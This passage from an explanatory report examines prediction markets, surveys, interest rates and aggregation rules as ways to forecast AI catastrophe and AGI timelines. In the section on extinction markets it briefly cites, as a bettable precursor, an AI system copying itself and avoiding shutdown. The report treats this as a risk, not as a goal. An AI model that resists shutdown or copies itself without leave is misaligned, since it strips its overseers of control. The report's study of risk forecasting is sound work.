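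For "no" to beat the bond, its price multiplied by 1.04¹⁰, or 1.48, must be less than 99 cents. "No" must therefore cost less than about 67 cents, so "yes" must cost more than about 33 cents. If "yes" costs less than that, a well-informed trader who plans to hold the contract until it resolves has no financial reason to correct the error. With a wait of one year instead of ten, the threshold for "yes" would be about 5 cents.

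A few enthusiasts or people betting for fun would be enough to keep the price of "yes" at 20 cents, because the traders who would normally bet against them have better uses for their money. A trader might buy "no" and hope to sell it at a profit long before the ten years are up, but this depends on other people correcting the price first.

Page and Clemen predicted that prices would be too close to 50% on distant questions, because a favourite costs more than a long shot and so waiting deters its buyers more. In the 1,787 Intrade markets they then checked, events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was worse when more than 100 days remained.

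Newer markets show much the same pattern. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money prediction markets. He used a slope to measure how far prices needed to move away from 50% to match outcomes, with 1 meaning no correction. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a question resolved to 1.32 more than a month before. With a slope of 1.32 and no other bias, a price of 20 cents corresponds to about a 14% chance. For political questions more than a month away, the slope was 1.73, which puts the chance at about 8% for the same price. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis covering 188,509 Polymarket markets, also found that the bias toward 50% grows with the horizon.

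A Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 is an unusually clear example of an inflated price for an unlikely event. For months, "no" traded at about 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that buying "no" and holding it would have earned about 4.2%, but only by locking up the money for most of the year. "Yes" could therefore trade at 4 cents without anyone believing that the Second Coming had a 4% chance of happening. Officials should be equally careful about treating a 4-cent price for an AI disaster as a 4% chance.

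Gebele and Matthes estimated how much traders discount prices for having to wait for payment, and corrected prices for it. This removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for near-certain outcomes to look more underpriced at longer horizons, but barely improved accuracy. In a sample of markets where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, the average Brier score was 0.032 within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 beyond 180 days. The correction reduced the score beyond 180 days only to 0.106. The wait for payment therefore explains much of the bias, but most of the extra error probably arises because distant events are harder to predict.

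None of this evidence comes close to covering ten years. The longest Intrade market in Page and Clemen's data lasted 649 days, and Le's Kalshi trades begin in 2021. Comparing horizons is also difficult because people ask different questions about next month and next year. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis of the play-money site, found that new markets a year from resolving contained almost no information beyond how often such questions resolve "yes", but the author decided to withdraw the analysis after a reader pointed out that it had selected markets using facts known only later.

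### Paying traders to wait

An obvious fix is to pay interest on stakes. Kalshi started doing so in October 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% reward on selected long-running markets in September 2025. In the ten-year example, interest equal to the bond's yield would lower the threshold from 33 cents to about 1 cent.

Maresca tested the effect of paying interest by having AI language models trade with one another, because no long-term market that paid interest had yet finished. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years made prices less accurate, and paying interest removed about 83% of that loss of accuracy. With the two-year wait, interest also raised the share of their wealth that the AI traders put into the market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% when the wait was four days.

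The distortion in the simulation was only 0.72 percentage points to begin with. Theory had predicted about 6 points, and Page and Clemen's data imply between 4.7 and 10.9. Either the problem is smaller than economists thought or AI traders are more patient and rational than people. Real traders may also compare the interest with what they expect to earn on stocks, which is usually more than 4%.

Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether paying interest improves prices. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as expected if interest helps, but the platforms also differ in their users, fees and questions. Polymarket's prices did not clearly improve when it introduced its 4% reward.

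Another fix applies to questions with several possible answers, such as which of eight periods AGI will arrive in. At most one answer can win, so a trader who bets against seven of them is certain to win at least six bets. Some Polymarket markets let traders convert that guaranteed payout into cash-like value early. Gebele and Matthes calculate that, if all seven answers are very unlikely, this reduces the distortion in their prices to about a seventh of its original size.

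### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Paying interest on bets doesn't help a market on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2040 has no financial reason to pay even a cent for "yes". "No" pays in every future in which its owner can spend the money, so as an investment it is worth the same to optimists and pessimists. Its price therefore depends on interest rates and on people who trade for non-financial reasons. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders may want to use a price to send a signal to the public. An extinction market would let them do this unusually cheaply.

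A contract on a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could pay out, since most people would survive, but the exchange might not survive or dollars might be of little use afterward. A trader who expects either problem will pay less for "yes" than their estimate of the risk would suggest.

Because nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, one solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. An optimist hands over $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. If bonds yield 4% a year, an optimist who sees a 1% chance of extinction in that time would want at least $150 back. A pessimist who sees a 20% chance would promise up to $185. Both would therefore accept $165, which corresponds to about a 10% chance of extinction.

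This is a loan, however, so the repayment also depends on whether the lender trusts the borrower. An optimist who saw a 10% chance that the pessimist would go bankrupt or refuse to pay would ask for about $166, even if they put the chance of extinction at only 1%. Smaller disagreements about the risk would be impossible to detect, because a 3% chance of extinction within the ten years justifies a repayment only $4 higher than a 0.4% chance does.

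Traders could bet on precursors rather than on extinction itself. A precursor is an event that would make a catastrophe more likely but that people would survive, such as an evaluator like METR finding that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a market can pay out, but its price gives only the chance of the precursor. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, someone who thinks the precursor would have a 5% chance of leading to extinction gets a 1% risk by that route, and someone who thinks the chance would be 0.5% gets 0.1%. The market doesn't test this tenfold disagreement. A frightening precursor might even reduce the risk by persuading governments to act.

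Traders can't invest play money in bonds, so they don't have to compare a long-range bet with bond returns. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* attributes mispriced long-range markets to the interest traders could earn in savings accounts, but that explanation doesn't apply to the examples it takes from Manifold, which uses play money. Long-range bets still tie up play money, so players may prefer questions that resolve next week. Manifold has used loans to reduce this problem. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* accepts that loans could improve long-range prices but notes that nobody has shown that they do, and it cites the site's AI extinction markets as examples of failure. A player who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to use the winnings, whether they are in dollars or points.

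Metaculus asks users for probabilities and scores them later, without requiring a stake. But a user who correctly forecasts extinction will never receive the score, and some users have joked about entering low numbers for that reason. At one point Metaculus users gave humanity a 0.3% chance of extinction before 2100 from any cause. A series of linked questions on the same site implied a 12% chance of losing more than 95% of the world's population by then, or 3.7% in a version that used Metaculus's own weighting. The extinction forecast is consistent with either estimate only if nearly every such collapse leaves survivors. It seems more likely that different people answered the questions, or that few of them checked one answer against another.

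### When platform users expect AGI

AGI is an easier subject for a platform, because people will probably be alive to see the answer. Metaculus has two long-running questions, one about "weakly general" AI and the other about "general" AI. The table combines figures from Metaculus, 80,000 Hours and a report by the technology news site The Decoder.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
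|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 50 years away |
| 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Early 2025 | – | 2031 |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Most of the movement came early. The forecast date for weakly general AI became more than 16 years earlier in about one year, roughly when ChatGPT came out. Since early 2025, forecasters have pushed the date for general AI back by two years and then brought it forward by more than two. Such quick reversals may mean that forecasters are following the news closely, or that they are overreacting to it.

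The median date in the 2023 forecast, January 2026, passed without the question resolving. Platform users may have been too optimistic, although the usual mistake in forecasting AI benchmarks is to be too pessimistic. But the question requires a single system to pass several different tests, including mathematics problems from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question could stay open because nobody has put one system through all the tests, even if AI can do everything the question was meant to test.

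The question about general AI is harder. One condition is a two-hour conversation, with images and audio as well as text, in which judges ask difficult questions and try to tell the system from a person. Another condition concerns robotics, which, as 80,000 Hours points out, makes the definition too strict for someone interested in AI that can do remote office work. The definition is also too loose, because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. An official worried about AI that can speed up AI research would learn little from knowing the exact date a system qualified.

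Manifold copied this question and its criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. In December 2025, its traders' expected date was early 2036, about three years later than the Metaculus median in February 2026. The two crowds may not disagree, because Manifold reports an average date and Metaculus a median. A small chance that AGI takes until the 2080s makes the average much later but hardly affects the median.

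Other markets are much vaguer. *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, also on Manifold, defined AGI as AI that can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, "much like a human being". Traders on such a question have to predict both what AI will be able to do and how someone will interpret the definition.

A real-money price for AGI would also need correcting for the interest traders forgo while their stakes are tied up. If a contract runs for four years and pays no interest on stakes, while bonds pay 4%, a trader who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in time would buy "yes" only below about 9 cents, and "no" only when "yes" costs more than about 23 cents. The price could move anywhere between those figures without giving this trader a reason to bet.

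Many platform users follow AI closely, so they represent non-experts in general poorly. An official who started from the LEAP experts' median of 2050 and adjusted it using Metaculus as the non-expert forecast would move the date much earlier. If the official instead used LEAP's public sample, which usually expected slower progress than the experts did, the date would probably move later.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence, though they stress that every method has serious limitations. However, the methods are less independent than they look, because platform users can read the surveys and the models, and everyone saw ChatGPT. All three may have moved because of the same news.

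### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond markets combine the views of far more people, with far more money at stake, than any prediction market. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that investors in these markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether it turned out well or badly. They reasoned that people who expect to be much richer in ten years, or dead, have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer higher interest to persuade them to lend.

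In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

*r* = *d* + *ag* + *x*.

Here *d* measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *a* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *d* is 1%, *a* is 1, *g* is 1.5% and *x* is 0, the rate is 2.5%. Expected growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%, while a 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 4.5%. Long-term real rates in 2023 were low, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors expected neither such rapid growth nor such a high risk of extinction.

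Borrowing partly avoids the problem that no one can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Someone who expects the world to end can borrow money and spend it now, which amounts to being paid in advance. If enough people did this, interest rates would rise before any disaster.

But moving the world's interest rates takes a lot of money. A few thousand worried AI researchers couldn't do it, since banks lend people only a limited multiple of their income. Professional investors control far more, but a fund manager who bets on events 15 years away may lose clients before being proved right. Low rates could mean that most investors have considered the prospect of transformative AI and rejected it, or that they have hardly thought about it.

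AI could also push interest rates down, because people may save more if they fear for their jobs and expect the gains to go mainly to the owners of AI companies. Rates also depend on government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations, so a change in them is hard to attribute to AI.

Later evidence is inconclusive. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average, whereas the simple model predicts a rise if releases make investors expect faster growth or greater danger. The releases may have made extreme outcomes seem less likely, or disappointed investors who had expected more. Because the study covered only a modest number of releases, other news could also have affected the average.

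Even a perfectly informed bond market would reveal little about small risks. The XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 0.04% a year. In the simple model, that would add 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add about 0.005. Real rates often move by more than that in a day. Low rates are some evidence against a very high near-term risk, such as a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, which would add about 7 points, but an official can't use them to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

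Sarma and colleagues also count investment in AI as a forecast, made by well-informed people with their own money at stake. Heavy spending on data centres suggests that investors expect AI to become much more useful. But it gives little information about the risk of catastrophe, because shareholders can only enjoy profits in futures they survive. Two investors who expect the same profits from AI if all goes well may pay almost the same for a share, even if one thinks extinction is ten times as likely as the other does.

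## Comparisons of aggregation methods

A prediction market automatically combines its traders' opinions into a price, but an official with a list of survey answers has to choose how to combine them. When all the answers are between 10% and 90%, the usual averages tend to be within about 3 percentage points of each other. For small risks, the choice of method can affect the result more than the choice of respondents.

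Suppose five people put the chance of an AI disaster at 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. The table shows six ways to pool their answers.

| Rule | Pooled risk |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.2% |
| Arithmetic mean, extremised | 0.5% |
| Median | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.35% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 1 in 81,000 |

### Averages that need only the forecasts

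The arithmetic mean of *n* probabilities is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*)/*n*. It is the right rule for someone who thinks exactly one of the five people is right and has no idea which. The 30% answer contributes 6 percentage points to the mean of 6.7%. If the lowest answer fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a trillion, the mean would still be 6.7%.

To calculate a trimmed mean, the official drops the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end here leaves (0.1 + 0.4 + 3)/3, or 1.2%. Trimming makes sense if the most extreme answers are probably mistakes, such as answers from people who misread the question. Nearly all of its effect here comes from dropping the 30% answer. Dropping only that answer would give 0.9%, and dropping only the 0.001% answer would give 8.4%.

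The median is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two. It works well if people are as likely to guess too high as too low, however large their errors are. The most worried person could switch from 30% to 90% without changing the median. But when answers are this far apart, a few new people can move it a lot. Two more answers of 0.01% would lower it from 0.4% to 0.1%.

To find the geometric mean of odds, the official converts each probability to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The five answers give pooled odds of about 1 to 285, or a probability of 0.35%. Dividing any one person's odds by ten lowers the pooled odds by 37%, whether that person started at 30% or at 0.1%. The method therefore suits someone who thinks the difference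 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 is as informative as the difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100.

The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the official pools the answers before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose all five people learn something that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by ten. The geometric mean becomes 3.4% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 6.7% gives 42%, but averaging the five updated answers gives 22%. Someone who believes that exactly one of the five is right should say 42%, because the evidence also makes the most worried person more likely to be right. Averaging the updated answers with equal weights doesn't account for this.

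### Extremising and its starting point

Extremising usually means moving a pooled probability *p* further from 50%, with the formula

*pᵃ* / (*pᵃ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵃ*).

This raises the pooled odds to the power *a*. An exponent of 1 leaves them unchanged, and the table above uses 2.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving an averaged forecast further from 50% could improve it. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence supports 99%, a forecaster can be at most 1 point too high but as much as 99 points too low, so the mean tends to fall below 99%. The median avoids this problem.

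The other reason applies to both the mean and the median. Forecasters with separate evidence can all be well calibrated while their average is too cautious, as in the earlier example of three people who each said 75%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) showed more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to combine them.

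In the example, squaring odds of 1 to 285 gives about 1 to 81,000. Only the most sceptical of the five gave a lower figure. Whether 1 to 81,000 is reasonable depends on how much their evidence overlaps. If all five had started at 50% and then seen completely separate evidence, the official should multiply their odds together, which is equivalent to using an exponent of 5 and gives about 1 in 1.9 trillion. If they had all seen the same evidence, the right exponent would be 1.

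But few people would start at 50% when judging whether a disaster will happen. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that extremising should mean moving away from the base rate, not from one half. If the starting odds are *s* and the pooled odds are *o*, the result is then *s* × (*o*/*s*)*ᵃ*. With an exponent of 2, the five answers give:

| Starting probability | Extremised result |
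|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0012% (1 in 81,000) |
| 5% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |

The assumed starting point strongly affects the results, as it did with the XPT's two medians. With the same answers and exponent, the results differ by a factor of about 1,000.

### Weights, contributions and small groups

If the forecasters have track records, the official can use a weighted average of their forecasts, *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*, in which the weights add up to 1 and more accurate forecasters get larger weights. This helps if accuracy on past questions predicts accuracy on the new one.

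An accurate forecaster may still add nothing to a crowd that already agrees with them. David Budescu and Eva Chen therefore proposed weighting people by their contribution, which is how much worse the crowd scores without them, averaged over many questions. Suppose two people give an event a 60% chance, a third gives it 90%, and it happens. Without the third person, the mean forecast is 60%, which has a Brier score of 0.16. With the third person, the mean is 70% and the score is 0.09, so that person contributed 0.07 on this question. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose average contribution isn't positive and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

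Contribution weighting comes closest of these rules to the official's problem. It would give almost no weight to a non-expert who repeats what the experts say, but it could give a large weight to a less accurate non-expert whose errors offset the experts' errors.

Estimating exact weights takes a lot of data, and badly estimated weights can do worse than equal ones. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed a simpler method that ranks people by their records and takes an equally weighted average of the forecasts from a small group at the top, so the official needs only a rough ranking. In the example, the mean of the best two forecasters' estimates could range from 0.05% to 16.5%, depending on who they were.

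### How far apart the XPT's answers were

The five invented answers differ by a factor of 30,000, which is small compared with the spread in the XPT. Among its 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, though two gave far lower ones. The experts' estimates for extinction by 2030 differed by a factor of up to about 10 billion.

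The two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, but answers within each group differ by far more. An official with the individual answers could change the pooled estimate more by switching the aggregation method than by switching groups.

A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, however high the other answers are, so the official has to replace it with a small positive probability. The pooled estimate then depends heavily on which probability is chosen. If a sixth person joined the five in the example and said 0%, replacing that with 1 in a million would give a pooled estimate of 0.09%, while replacing it with 1 in a quadrillion would give 0.0029%. The arithmetic mean would be 5.6% in both cases.

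A respondent who typed 0 probably didn't have a specific number like 1 in a million or 1 in a billion in mind. People find very small probabilities hard to express, so the difference between two such answers may reflect little about what they know. This is a reason to prefer the median, which doesn't depend on exactly how small the lowest answers are.

### Gains on questions with known answers

Baron and colleagues tested extremising on 80 questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters rated their own expertise on each question. The researchers split them into a more expert and a less expert half, then looked for the extremising exponent that gave each half the best Brier score.

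| Group and average | Best exponent | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremising improved the less expert half's mean by 29% and the more expert half's by 21%, which moved the less expert half from slightly behind to slightly ahead. This is what one would expect if the less expert forecasters each knew a little, knew different things and forecast cautiously.

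That is the most encouraging result for non-experts in this literature, but several features of the study weaken it. Baron and colleagues chose the exponents after seeing the answers to the same questions. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and extremising would have made it worse. Both halves were educated volunteers who were keen on forecasting. Accuracy also improved when the researchers weighted forecasts by self-rated expertise, which gave no weight to the people who felt least expert.

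Methods that work with odds also did better in other tests. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) pooled forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. Its formula, which extremises the geometric mean of odds, beat several common rules. The geometric mean of odds without extremising also beat the arithmetic mean and the median. On another set of forecasts, submitted by volunteers through a website, a different method corrected each person's probabilities for the crowd's usual biases and then averaged the log odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a plain average on questions that weren't used to fit the method, so hindsight can't explain the gain.

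Organisers often combine extremising with giving more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, as the Good Judgment Project did. In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, extremising was the least useful of these three steps, improving the Brier score by 3% after the other two had been applied. Extremising is meant to account for evidence that forecasters don't share, and the traders may have had little of it because they could all see the market price.

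Results from 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus are similar. The table gives Brier scores on the modern scale.

| Rule | All forecasts equal | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Extremised away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Extremised away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule by 10% to 12%, more than switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds did. Extremising away from 50% helped a little, and doing so away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", helped more. A site with a long history can estimate that share in advance, though not exactly.

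The best exponent for one crowd may be wrong for another. An exponent of 2.5, about what worked well for the Good Judgment Project's mean forecasts, worsened the logarithmic score on an earlier set of 847 Metaculus questions. The best exponent can also change over time. By the site's own measure, Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% in the following period, so an exponent fitted to the early questions would have been too high for the later ones.

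A method's small advantage can also disappear in later tests. The geometric mean of probabilities once did best among the simple rules on Metaculus. It gives slightly lower forecasts than the geometric mean of odds, which may have helped because users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommended it for crowds with that bias, but the advice was withdrawn after a later test no longer showed an advantage.

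None of these tests covers risks as small as those in the XPT. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. Extremising a forecast of a rare disaster from 0.35% to 1 in 81,000 would improve its Brier score by about 0.00001 if the disaster didn't happen, an improvement too small for any realistic test to detect. If the disaster did happen, the forecast's penalty under the logarithmic score would double.

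### A few good forecasters or everyone

According to a reader's comment on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick found that small groups of top performers did slightly better than whole crowds across 90 data sets. The analysis itself, by a Metaculus employee, was less favourable to small groups. It compared the 5 to 30 users with the best reputations against everyone else on 1,033 yes-or-no questions, each with at least 50 forecasters.

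The top five users did worse than all the remaining users combined. The top 20 or 30 beat the remaining users, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. The whole crowd nearly always beat the top group. Removing even just the users with the lowest reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate, perhaps because new users start with a low reputation and some of them forecast well. Metaculus's own algorithm, which includes everyone but gives more weight to people with good records and then extremises the result, usually produced the best forecast.

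The crowd's advantage may come partly from newer information, since at least one of several hundred users has usually updated recently, while a top forecaster's last answer may be months old. This difference in timing matters much less in a survey where everyone answers in the same week. The result doesn't contradict the superforecasters' good record, because their organisers chose them by other criteria and had many of them work in teams.

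Pooling everyone clearly failed in one test of AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares 274 AI systems, or bots, with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below them. On a yes-or-no question, a 12-point gap is like the bots giving 71%, and the professionals 80%, to something that happened.

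The ten-bot team lost to the professionals by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. For the spring comparison, Metaculus picked the best bots by their results on questions the professionals hadn't answered, so the bots weren't chosen for lucky results on the questions used in the comparison. The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, and scores fell as teams grew larger, levelling off at about 50 bots.

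Metaculus used the median on yes-or-no questions, so a few extreme answers don't explain the large team's poor score. A median can still be inaccurate when most forecasters are weak and make similar mistakes. Bots often make similar mistakes because many use models from the same few companies and read the same news services. In spring, Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots, all with the same prompt, to compare AI models. The maker of one successful bot, which combines several models, included xAI's Grok because Grok's errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

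Large crowds of people and large crowds of bots gave opposite results, probably because the bots varied more in skill and had less independent information. An official pooling experts with the public has to judge which of these cases theirs more closely resembles. On AI benchmarks, the public usually erred in the same direction as the experts and by more, which is closer to the bot case. The first LEAP surveys also had about four times as many members of the public as experts, so the median of all their answers combined would have been close to the public's median. If the official wants to include both groups, it is safer to pool each separately and then decide how to weight them.

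### Applying the rules to AI catastrophe

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, distinguish three ways pooling can improve a forecast: by reducing bias, reducing random noise or bringing together more information. Some of these improvements are harder to get than others when forecasting catastrophe by 2100.

Any average of forecasts reduces noise, even without scores of forecasters' past accuracy, but correcting a bias requires those scores, as do accuracy weights, contribution weights and selection by track record. Scores exist for AI benchmarks, so an official can reasonably use them to weight forecasts of next year's benchmarks. For forecasts of extinction, the official would have to use weights from other kinds of questions, and in the XPT, accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk. Organisers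 could instead score people on how well they predict one another's answers, but that does not measure their accuracy about AI.

Giving recent forecasts more weight doesn't require accuracy scores, and it is easy to justify when much has changed since the older forecasts were made. For example, the XPT's participants gave their answers before ChatGPT came out. But most of the gain measured so far comes from questions that were close to resolving, when the latest news often settles the answer. Nobody knows whether a forecast about 2100 made in 2026 is 10% better than one made in 2022.

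Extremising a pooled forecast to combine more of the forecasters' information requires knowing how much their evidence overlaps and what probability they started from. Participants in the XPT had read one another's arguments, which suggests an exponent close to 1, and so little extremising. AI catastrophe has no base rate to use as the starting probability.

Under one proposal, well-calibrated people with little knowledge of a subject could supply the starting point, and the official would then move the experts' forecast further away from it. With the XPT's median forecasts for extinction, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, an exponent of 2 for this adjustment gives 20%. The superforecasters' low estimate would therefore raise the official's forecast above the experts'. This would make sense if the experts had started from the superforecasters' view and then each found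 separate reasons for concern. But the tournaments suggest that the groups started from different assumptions, so the 20% would mostly be a product of the method.

That leaves the arithmetic mean, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. An official can apply them to any list of answers (once any zeros have been replaced), but we can't tell from resolved questions which is best for risks of 0.1%. The choice depends mainly on how the official wants to treat extreme answers. The arithmetic mean suits an official who thinks the most worried person may have understood something the others missed. If the official thinks all five were judging the same evidence and some misjudged it badly, the median or the geometric mean of odds is a better fit.

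The choice of method matters less once each group has pooled its own answers. Combining 3% with 0.38% gives 1.7% by the arithmetic mean and 1.1% by the geometric mean of odds. For individual answers, the choice can change a policy decision. In the earlier example, a safety rule cuts the risk by a tenth and is worth adopting if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points. With that example's five answers, the official would adopt the rule based on the arithmetic mean (a reduction of 0.67 points) or the trimmed mean (0.12), but reject it based on the median (0.04) or the geometric mean of odds (0.035).

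## Methods for questions that will not be answered in time

Forecasts about 2100 will resolve too late for accuracy prizes to motivate anyone. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a prize that can be paid within weeks. Organisers would recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast comes to the other team's median. Reciprocal scoring is a form of intersubjective scoring, which scores people against other people's answers instead of against the outcome.

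### Paying people to predict one another

If each team expects the other to try to get the right answer, each can best match the other by working out the right answer too. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

But forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on a worse answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them write 0, the third loses the prize by doing the modelling and writing 500 million. The answers that take less effort stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the modelling, and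 everyone expects careful modelling to lead to the same number.

People forecasting AI extinction can't expect careful work to lead to the same number. The XPT's experts and superforecasters argued for months and still ended up eightfold apart. Someone with an unusual view therefore has to choose between stating it and winning the prize. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate is *t*, they expect the other team's median to be *m*, and they give weight *a* to being right and weight *b* to matching the other team. If they want to keep both squared errors small, they should report

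(*at* + *bm*)/(*a* + *b*).

A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but expects a median forecast of 1% would report 5.5% if they cared equally about reporting their own belief and winning the prize for matching the median, and 1.9% if the prize mattered nine times as much. This conflict doesn't arise in the model used by Karger and colleagues, because each forecaster gets a separate and unbiased hint about the truth. Their best guess about the truth is therefore also their best guess about everyone else's average.

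The method can still work when one forecaster knows a fact that others could find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it makes sense to assume that the other team will take it into account. But a forecaster who is convinced by a theoretical argument that most of the other team has heard and rejected would do better to ignore it.

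### Tests on questions with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of an online survey panel to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win $100 for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that nobody would score their answers. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the unscored group's average.

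| Group | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Unscored | −0.34 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

Paying people to predict superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as paying them to predict the outcome. On a second measure, which scored each person's whole range of forecasts, paying them to predict the outcome worked slightly better. Each prize closed about a third of the gap between unscored laypeople and superforecasters, so motivation explains part of that gap but probably not most of it.

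The experiment shows that the method can motivate ordinary people when they have good reason to expect the panel to be close to the truth. They have good reason to expect this of superforecasters on questions about next month, but not of anyone on questions about 2100.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating American COVID-19 deaths and how 13 policies or policy combinations would change them. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Their combined forecast was that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save more than 40,000 lives that year.

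Nobody can check that number directly, because the United States didn't adopt the whole package, but the forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual total was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months. The teams could consult the same epidemiological models and news, so their agreement on policies may partly reflect shared sources. Paying them to agree would not have removed an error they shared.

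An official could use reciprocal scoring to get more effort from a public survey, but should choose carefully whose answers the public has to predict. If people win money for matching AI experts, their forecast becomes a noisy estimate of the experts' forecast and deserves no weight.

Non-experts might contribute more if organisers used the method to reward something other than probability estimates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests also scoring people on how well they predict which questions and explanations other forecasters will find informative. A layperson who finds a flaw in an expert's argument could then earn a reward without estimating the risk well. The paper acknowledges that the gains in information may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

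### Why good predictors of others gave lower estimates

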